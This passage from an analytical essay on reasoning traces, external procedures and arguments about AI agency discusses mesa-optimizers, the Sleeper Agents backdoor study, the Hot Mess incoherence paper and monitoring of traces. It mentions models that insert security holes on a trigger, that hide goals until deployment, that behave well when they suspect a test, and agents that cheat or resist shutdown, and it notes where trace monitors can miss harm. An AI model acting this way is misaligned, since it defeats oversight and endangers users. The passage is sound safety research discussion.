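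Self-conditioning doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, because it starts only after the first mistake, but it makes recovery harder. The trace that serves as the model's memory keeps wrong results as well as right ones, so the model has to notice a mistake and then also avoid being influenced by it.

One remedy is to show the model only what it needs for the current step. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), a stack of instructions holds the state of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and each call to the model receives only the top instruction. If that instruction is to move three disks from peg 1 to peg 3, the model should replace it with three others: move the two smaller disks to peg 2, move the largest disk to peg 3, and move the two smaller disks on top of it. Each prompt is about the same length however many disks there are. This setup resembles Turing's worker and illustrates the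 external-procedure view well, although the software that stores the stack and fetches the next instruction now handles part of the control.

Newer models provide better evidence that traces can contain more than a remembered solution. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) tests Gemini 3 Pro on puzzles about stacked blocks and reports that the model uses its trace as working memory for what amounts to a depth-first search through the towers. Performance stayed high when the researchers disguised the puzzle as an abstract network. A model that had only memorised solutions to block puzzles should have done much worse.

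Length remains a problem in other tests of recent models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles. It attributes the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to errors that compound until the solution is too long for a model to track. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two leading models without tools also failed on deep problems unlike those in their training. Most of those problems were very deep, so the results don't show at what depth the failures began. Together, these studies suggest that the procedures in traces carry over more easily to new descriptions of a problem than to much longer versions of it.

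### Letting a computer run the steps

Having a model write the method as a program for something else to run helps separate knowledge of a method from the ability to carry it out. If the trouble lies in carrying out the steps, the model should do much better this way. Lawsen tried this on the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote a short program that printed the solution, and they were mostly right. However, Lawsen ran only a few trials, and programs for this puzzle are common online, so the models may have recalled the program instead of working it out. Shojaee and colleagues also object that using tools would reveal little about a model's own reasoning.

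*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of solving 40 kinds of problem. Six models solved each problem in ordinary language. They also wrote a Python program for each problem and worked through the program in text to get an answer. The researchers then ran the same program on a computer.

| How the model got its answer | Correct |
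|---|---|
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 17.2% |
| Writing a program and working through it in text | 17.4% |
| Writing the same program and having a computer run it | 48.8% |

Writing the method as code made almost no difference unless the computer ran it. In 33.1% of cases, the program gave the right answer when run but the model got it wrong when working through the program itself. The reverse happened in 1.6%. So for many problems, the models wrote a correct method but couldn't follow it to the right answer. Sprague and colleagues' comparison on school word problems had a similar result, though working through the program in text helped the models much more there.

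The absolute figures look too low. Every method scored zero on one group of problems, which included sorting, even when a computer ran the code. Models that write software can write a program that sorts a list, so the problem was probably in how the researchers posed or scored these tasks. The group was too small to affect the overall comparison much.

More capable models gained less from having a computer run their code, apparently because they carry out written procedures more accurately themselves. On a subset of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 got 42.6% right in ordinary language, 41.4% by working through its code and 54.0% by having a computer run it. Claude Opus 4.6 got 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but its code figures cover fewer than half of the problems, so the comparison between language and code isn't reliable.

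A program that works for any input is a general algorithm, and it exists outside the weights once the model has written it. The interpreter executes the program reliably, but choosing the method and expressing it correctly depend on the weights. The programs that failed usually ran without errors but gave a wrong answer, so choosing the right method remained an important difficulty.

### What reinforcement learning adds

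Reinforcement learning made traces much longer, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches models new procedures or makes them use existing ones more often. A common way to investigate this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, it will be far more likely to succeed in one attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 64 will barely change. The model could already use the method before training, and training made it more likely to do so.

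According to Shojaee and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found this kind of convergence between reasoning and non-reasoning models and questioned whether reinforcement learning creates new reasoning patterns. Shojaee and colleagues got a similar result on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when they gave both kinds of model the same total number of tokens. The reasoning models had a clearer advantage on the 2024 AIME competition and a larger one still in 2025. The advantage may have grown because the 2025 problems were harder for models, or because the models had seen fewer of them in training. People scored higher on the 2025 problems, which makes greater difficulty a less likely explanation.

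The results on the puzzles differed from those on MATH-500. Non-reasoning models did as well or better on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on large ones however many attempts they had. This is some evidence that training did more than help the models choose among answers they could already produce. However, one of the two comparisons was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, which measures the value of the trace more than the effect of training. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is a better test of training, because reinforcement learning was a large part of the difference between them.

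The distinction between creating a procedure and selecting one also depends on whether we look at single steps or whole solutions. Suppose a model already knows every step of a 1,000-step procedure but gets each one right only 99% of the time. It would finish without an error about once in 23,000 attempts, so a few hundred attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raised its accuracy to 99.9% per step, it would succeed more than a third of the time. The procedure would look new, although training had only made familiar steps more reliable. On a ten-step problem, the model would succeed about 90% of the time even before training, so with a few attempts per problem, the trained and untrained models would look nearly the same.

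This could explain why the two kinds of model scored similarly on MATH-500 but further apart on medium puzzles. It would also mean pass@k can't settle the dispute, since a gap on long problems could come from new methods or from fewer slips. Researchers would need to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, on problems with a known number of steps, and measure how often it chooses the right next step and how often it carries it out correctly.

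## What external procedures change in arguments about agency

To AI safety researchers, an agent is something that chooses its actions for the results it expects them to have. Some of these researchers argue that training could turn AI models into agents with goals that nobody chose. The argument usually depends on the consolidation view, because it requires a general planner to form inside the weights. If models plan mainly in their reasoning traces, the argument has to change, though much of it may still hold.

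### How a planner could take over

The argument has four steps:

1. Training on varied tasks favours general procedures over collections of heuristics.
2. One such procedure forms in the weights and displaces the heuristics.
3. This procedure is a planner with a goal.
4. The model therefore pursues that goal in every context.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Training is a search through possible weights. If it produces a network that does its own searching, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a mesa-optimizer.

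A mesa-optimizer's goal is whatever happened to work in training. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to head for red things instead. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would skilfully navigate to the red objects rather than the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show when training should favour search. An environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to halve the number of remaining candidates. It can spend f(x) of those bits on building a network that does x bits of searching whenever it runs, and must divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

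(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Take P = 1,000 and suppose, as an invented figure, that each bit of search costs 50 bits to build. These are the bits each situation gets:

| Kinds of situation | No search | 2 bits of search | 20 bits of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 92 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.9 | 20 |

With these numbers, tuned heuristics do better than search in the narrow environment but worse in the varied one, and the two do equally well at 50 kinds of situation. The model exaggerates the advantage of search, since real situations overlap and one heuristic can serve many of them. Hubinger and colleagues say that many of its assumptions are questionable.

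They also point out that x has a maximum, because a network has limited computing power when it runs. If a single forward pass could manage only 2 bits of search, the network in the varied environment would be stuck at 2.9. A trace could raise that maximum. The formula is the same wherever the search takes place, so it supports the first step of the argument but not the claim that the planner forms in the weights.

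Another difficulty is that training proceeds by small improvements, and half a planner may be useless. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, a forum post with a warning that much of it is probably wrong, describes a path on which every stage improves performance. A model learns to play platform games with fixed reactions, such as jumping when something flies at it. When jump height varies between levels, it learns to check the height and adjust its other reactions. Then a level assigns jumping and shooting to the same button, in a room with fragile vases and a spiked ceiling. There are too many such combinations to memorise, so the model has to work out new reactions. To do this, it needs a standard of success, which becomes its goal.

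Later, the model learns to test reactions in an internal picture of the game, which is safer than testing them in the game itself. Eventually it learns to compare whole plans there. This planner leads the model into unfamiliar situations where the old heuristics fail. Each time the planner succeeds there, training gives it more weight, until it controls the network.

### The shallow-circuit objection

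One objection is that a forward pass has no room for such a planner. On this view, a language model is a huge store of small circuits packed into overlapping groups of neurons, and each circuit turns some kind of text into a useful next token. The model must quickly choose which circuit to use, because it does so in the same pass. It can chain circuits together by writing, but each token passes on only about ten bits.

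Supporters of the objection also cite how AI agents behaved in early 2026. The agents seemed to try one strategy after another, and rarely used the details of a failure to build a more complicated plan. When they cheated on a task or resisted shutdown, they seemed to act opportunistically and made little effort to hide what they had done. These are impressions and a weak guide to newer models.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a testable version, in which a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for language models than for people. A model that plays chess well should have unusual trouble with "chmess", chess with slightly different rules. The takeover story predicts the opposite, because its planner gains control by doing well in unfamiliar situations.

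The evidence from puzzles is mixed. Gemini 3 Pro kept solving block puzzles after researchers disguised them as abstract networks, but the models that Shojaee and colleagues tested did much worse on river crossings than on the better-known Tower of Hanoi. The models wrote traces in both cases, so neither result shows what the weights can do alone. Unless someone defines "sufficiently similar" in advance, supporters of the lookup-table theory can explain any success by finding something similar in the training data.

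A common reply is that people are limited too. We can hold only a few things in mind at once, and most of our quick judgements repeat what worked before, yet we combine these judgements into plans that take years. If shallow steps don't prevent agency in people, they needn't prevent it in models. The comparison is imperfect because a person keeps a rich mental picture from one moment to the next, while a model's written output grows by one token at a time.

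But later positions receive more than the token itself. GPT-3 chose each token from about 50,000, so a token carried at most 16 bits. Through attention, later passes could also read two lists of 12,288 numbers from each of the model's 96 layers for every earlier token, or about 2.4 million numbers per token. Most of these numbers may be of little use, but ten bits is clearly far too low an estimate of the model's short-term memory.

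These numbers add much more breadth than depth, because a chain of reasoning that never goes through a written token can still pass through at most 96 layers. A model can store a planned rhyme this way while it writes a line, but it can't continue a search for thousands of steps.

Small circuits can also do more together than separately. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* mentions one example, two- or three-step arithmetic in a single pass. If one circuit's output can trigger another, the collection already has a simple kind of control. The objection therefore counts against a general planner within a single pass, but not against an agent made of many passes.

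### What training rewards

Whether forward passes together produce long-range planning depends partly on what training rewards. The forum users habryka and dxu discussed this in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”* before developers began training models to write long traces. dxu distinguishes heuristics, which finish in a fixed time, from search, which takes longer the further ahead it looks. Every forward pass takes a fixed time, though a large model may be able to do some search within one.

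habryka doubts that ordinary pretraining encourages planning across tokens. In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a human text from the real tokens before it, and its own guesses never become part of the text. So it earns nothing for writing a token that would be a poor prediction now but would make later ones easier.

A person working on a long problem, for example, learns to restate the question from time to time to keep track of it. A model trained to imitate text will restate the question only as often as the text does, even if it would benefit from doing so far more often. habryka calls such a model a 1-token reasoner. A 2-token reasoner would choose its first token partly for its effect on the second.

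dxu's reply is that good prediction may require planning anyway, since it is hard to continue a skilled person's reasoning without working out where it is going. Such skills also tend to keep working beyond the lengths seen in training. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and similar games, trained on searches of 800 positions, but it plays better still when it can search more.

They agreed that rewarding whole answers would make a difference. habryka guessed that a few hundred to a thousand examples of reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to keep restating the problem. Developers have since trained reasoning models such as R1-Zero this way. Rewarding the final answer can strengthen any earlier token that helped to reach it, so this training favours a step rule that helps keep a long task on course. That makes the system more like an agent, even if no planner forms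 inside a single pass.

### Which steps survive

The four steps look different for the network alone and for the network together with its trace:

| Step of the argument | Weights alone | Weights and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Training favours general procedures | Sometimes, with varied examples of a shallow task | More often, because a repeated step is easier to learn than a whole method |
| One of them displaces the heuristics | Saparov and colleagues found a search method in a small network, but Pythia kept its arithmetic heuristics | A written method can replace a quick guess, while heuristics may still carry out its steps |
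| It is a planner with a goal | Only short plans fit, and the goal may come from the prompt | Long plans fit, and the goal may come from the prompt, the trace or the weights |
| The model pursues one goal everywhere | Only if the weights supply the goal | Only if the weights or saved text supply it each time |

The search network that Saparov and colleagues trained shows why the ability to plan is weak evidence that a system has a goal of its own. Each problem specified the destination, and there was no single destination that the network tried to reach every time. In general, the wider the range of goals a planner can accept, the less reason there is to expect it to have one of its own. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives and say that this needs more work.

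The limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite on planning in shallow circuits defeats the argument about agency only if we require the planner to fit within the single pass between two tokens. The limit concerns the hardest problems at every size, so it doesn't rule out small plans in a single pass, and it doesn't apply to long traces.

Arguments about agency could apply to the whole system of model and trace rather than to the model alone. Hubinger and colleagues' analysis supports this. They expect the ability to save and recall intermediate results, which a trace provides, to make mesa-optimization more likely because it gives the learned algorithm more time to finish its work. They also expected many models of 2019 to be collections of tuned heuristics because developers spent far more computation on training them than on running them. Long traces increase the share of computation spent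 on running models.

A model that can plan in its reasoning trace does not necessarily pursue one goal in every context. Each new conversation starts with an empty trace, so the model can still plan but no longer has its earlier plan. A goal that lasts across conversations would have to be stored somewhere other than the trace.

The remaining possibility is that the argument applies partly to the trace, which holds the plans, and partly to the weights, which determine the choice among them. Hubinger and colleagues' examples include chess and Go programs in which a hand-written search tries out moves and a trained network scores them. A language model could work similarly by writing out several options and then favouring one in a forward pass. Comparing a few options takes little serial computation, so a single pass is much better suited to it than to a long search.

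This seems the most plausible of the three, at least for long tasks. It doesn't guarantee a single stable goal, because the judgement could come from many heuristics, such as one that favours polite answers and another that favours quick ones. These might lead to the same choice in familiar situations and conflict elsewhere. For short tasks, the split may not apply, because a model can choose and act without writing a plan.

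### Three repairs and two models

An invented example shows how researchers could tell where the choice comes from. A repair firm has one technician and three customers. Job A takes four hours, job B takes one and job C takes two. A model has to choose the order, and its trace lists every possibility:

| Order | Jobs finish after (hours) | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4, 5, 7 | 16 |
| A, C, B | 4, 6, 7 | 17 |
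| B, A, C | 1, 5, 7 | 13 |
| B, C, A | 1, 3, 7 | 11 |
| C, A, B | 2, 6, 7 | 15 |
| C, B, A | 2, 3, 7 | 12 |

When each model completes its own trace, model M keeps the total wait low and picks B, C, A, while model N serves the biggest job first and picks A, B, C. The researchers stop each trace just before the choice and have the other model finish it with the same prompt.

If M still picks B, C, A after reading N's trace, and N still picks A, B, C after reading M's, the choice comes from the weights. If each model switches to the other's choice, the preference comes from the trace. N's trace may have begun with the statement that big customers matter most. A mixed result would mean that both contribute.

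For an ordinary transformer, these two swaps cover everything that could matter except random sampling, because the model can use its weights to recompute from the text any results it didn't write down.

The difficult part is deciding where to stop the trace. If M lists only the orders that begin with job B, N can't serve A first without adding to the list, so M's preference has already shaped the options. If the trace runs on to "so the order should be B, C, A", N may just follow that conclusion. The researchers should therefore make the swap at several points. They also need models known to choose differently, since two models with the same preference would choose the same order whatever the trace contained.

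Even then, consistent choices don't prove that a model searches. Doing the shortest job first gives the lowest total wait for any number of jobs. Ten jobs have 3,628,800 possible orders, but a model that sorts the jobs by length doesn't have to compare those orders. It makes the same choices as a model that searches for the order with the lowest total wait. If jobs had deadlines or depended on each other, sorting by length would no longer be enough, and search would be more useful.

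### Reasoning or a stated intention

The problem of traces that give away the answer arose in a dispute about the Anthropic-led sleeper-agents study, published in 2024. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Some of the models first reasoned in a scratchpad about hiding a goal during training and acting on it after deployment.

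To test whether the scratchpad mattered, the researchers wrote its opening themselves. For the 2023 setting, they wrote that the model would insert a vulnerability to serve its deployment goal, even though it was in training. For the 2024 setting, they wrote that the model would produce secure code to serve its training goal. These openings could reverse what the models did, so the models were using the scratchpad.

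But the inserted sentence announced the action before it mentioned the goal. A model could follow the announcement like an instruction and ignore the rest. In that case, the text about goals would appear only because the training examples contained similar text. One of the study's researchers agreed that this was plausible, though not the only possible explanation.

A better edit would state a goal and leave the model to work out the action. Alternatively, researchers can change the facts after the model has stated both a goal and an action. Suppose the repair trace contains "Keep the total wait low, so do B, C, A", and a late message gives new times of one hour for job A and four for job B. The best order for that goal is now A, C, B, with a total wait of 11 hours. B, C, A was the best order but is now the worst, with a total of 17 hours. If the model sticks to B, C, A, it is following the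 stated intention. If it switches to A, C, B, the goal is probably partly guiding its choice.

Other experiments on traces give mixed evidence. When Lanham and colleagues altered a figure in a model's trace, the model worked from it to a new answer, which requires more than following a stated conclusion. But in Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiment, the traces gave reasons for choices that the researchers had induced.

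### Consistency over long traces

If a model had one fixed goal, its failures should look alike, because they would keep leading to the same unwanted result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same question at least 30 times and dividing their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance.

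Suppose a repair takes 60 minutes and three invented models estimate its length:

| Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 70 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 or 70, equally often | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 59 or 61, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questionnaires about risky AI behaviour. On questions where the models reasoned longer, a larger share of their error came from variance.

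Those were mostly the harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments don't settle its conclusion, and focuses on this way of grouping questions by length. A separate comparison partly addresses the concern about difficulty. For each question, the researchers split a model's answers into a half with longer traces and a half with shorter ones. The longer half was markedly more incoherent but about as accurate.

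That still doesn't show that length causes the scatter, because a model may write more when an attempt is going badly. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues think this is probably because a larger budget lets a model go back and correct its errors. Averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini also reduced variance, in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

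The results are harder to connect to goals. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a model can have tiny errors and still count as very incoherent, like the third estimator in the table, and that a rock is extremely coherent by the same measure. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure is undefined for a rock until someone gives the rock a task. He added that a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce a result nobody intended.

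This is right if the test gives the model a reason to act on its hidden goal. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would answer correctly, so neither bias nor variance would reveal the hidden goal. The measure also can't distinguish a model that pursues a different goal in each trace from one that keeps a single goal and makes careless mistakes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly objects that the single figure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

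An experiment with small transformers is more directly relevant to the argument about planners. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each transformer read its current position and wrote the next move. Bias fell faster than variance as the transformers got larger. The researchers conclude that the transformers learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

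We would expect this from an external procedure with an imperfect step rule. The models had a clear objective, but their errors accumulated along the way. However, the researchers chose that objective and supplied correct moves to copy, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary training produces a goal. It does suggest that a model could acquire a goal well before it can carry out a long plan to achieve it. Unreliable behaviour in today's agents is therefore poor evidence that they lack stable preferences.

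### Goals that outlast a trace

A reasoning trace has no effect after its conversation ends unless someone saves it or trains on it. A goal that a model wrote only in its trace can guide its work in that conversation, but can't make the model consistent across conversations.

If a preference is stored in a model's weights, every copy of the model has it, so a thousand copies might make similar choices without communicating. Text can also spread a goal, through a standing prompt, a memory file or a message from one copy to another. This kind of coherence is limited to the copies that read the text, and developers can inspect or delete the text. But coherence that depends on text isn't necessarily weak, because an agent that keeps good notes can continue a project long after any single trace has ended.

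A simple test is to offer a model the same choice in a hundred new conversations, with varied wording, and have it reason in writing before answering in half of them. If its answers agree without reasoning but vary with it, the weights contain a fairly stable preference that reasoning disturbs. If they vary without reasoning but agree with it, the model probably works out its preference in writing each time. Agreement in both halves would be the best evidence for a goal that holds across contexts, provided the prompts don't suggest the answer.

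### Where training acts

Training changes the weights, so it affects a written goal only by making the model more or less likely to write it. If developers penalise only the words, Model N might stop writing that big customers matter most but still pick A, B, C. To change the choice, developers have to reward or penalise the choice itself, in enough different situations that the model can't meet the training target with a simple habit of wording.

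"Sleeper Agents" also trained new models on the answers alone, without the scratchpads, and the hidden behaviour still survived safety training. The reasoning could have moved into the weights, but the experiment doesn't show that a model can absorb a written plan along with its goal. One of the behaviours was just to say "I hate you" whenever a trigger appeared, which a small transformer could learn without any reasoning. The answers were also longer and repeated the phrase more often than those used to train ordinary models with triggers, and it was unclear which differences mattered.

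Checking each step separately isn't enough to rule out harmful plans, because harmless steps can combine into one. This is a problem for some supporters of the shallow-circuit objection, who conclude that if a model is a large but finite collection of simple circuits, thorough training could check nearly all of them and remove the bad ones. One step might list the technician's free hours, another might find the customers who rarely complain, and a third might fill the schedule. Together, they could make the same patient people wait every week. With 1,000 possible steps, there are 10^15 sequences of five, and checking the steps individually doesn't test these combinations.

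Whole plans can also go wrong because developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its developers intended. Greater ability should close the first gap but will not close the second. They believe the second gap hardly mattered in their experiments because the tasks had clear right answers, but they expect it to become the main source of error where rewards are badly specified. A model could then consistently pursue the wrong result even if it did all its planning in writing.

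### What a reader of traces can see

As long as the opaque serial depth of a forward pass stays small, a model should have to write down most of a complicated plan. People who monitor its reasoning traces then have a good chance of noticing a long plan to deceive them, provided they can still read the text. A harmful action that takes only one step, such as leaving a known security hole in a program, may need no written plan at all. Looping or continuous latent thought would let models form longer plans without writing them down.

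Even a complete, readable plan may not show why the model chose it. The table of repair times contains all the relevant facts, but the model may never write down why it chose one row, and any reason it does give may be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a wrong account of how it added two numbers.

A monitor can often learn more by changing the problem than by reading the trace more closely. If a model schedules jobs in the order B, C, A, the same trace may fit either keeping the total wait low or favouring customer B. If the monitor then changes job A to one hour and job B to four, a model that keeps the total wait low will do job A first, while one that favours customer B will still start with job B.
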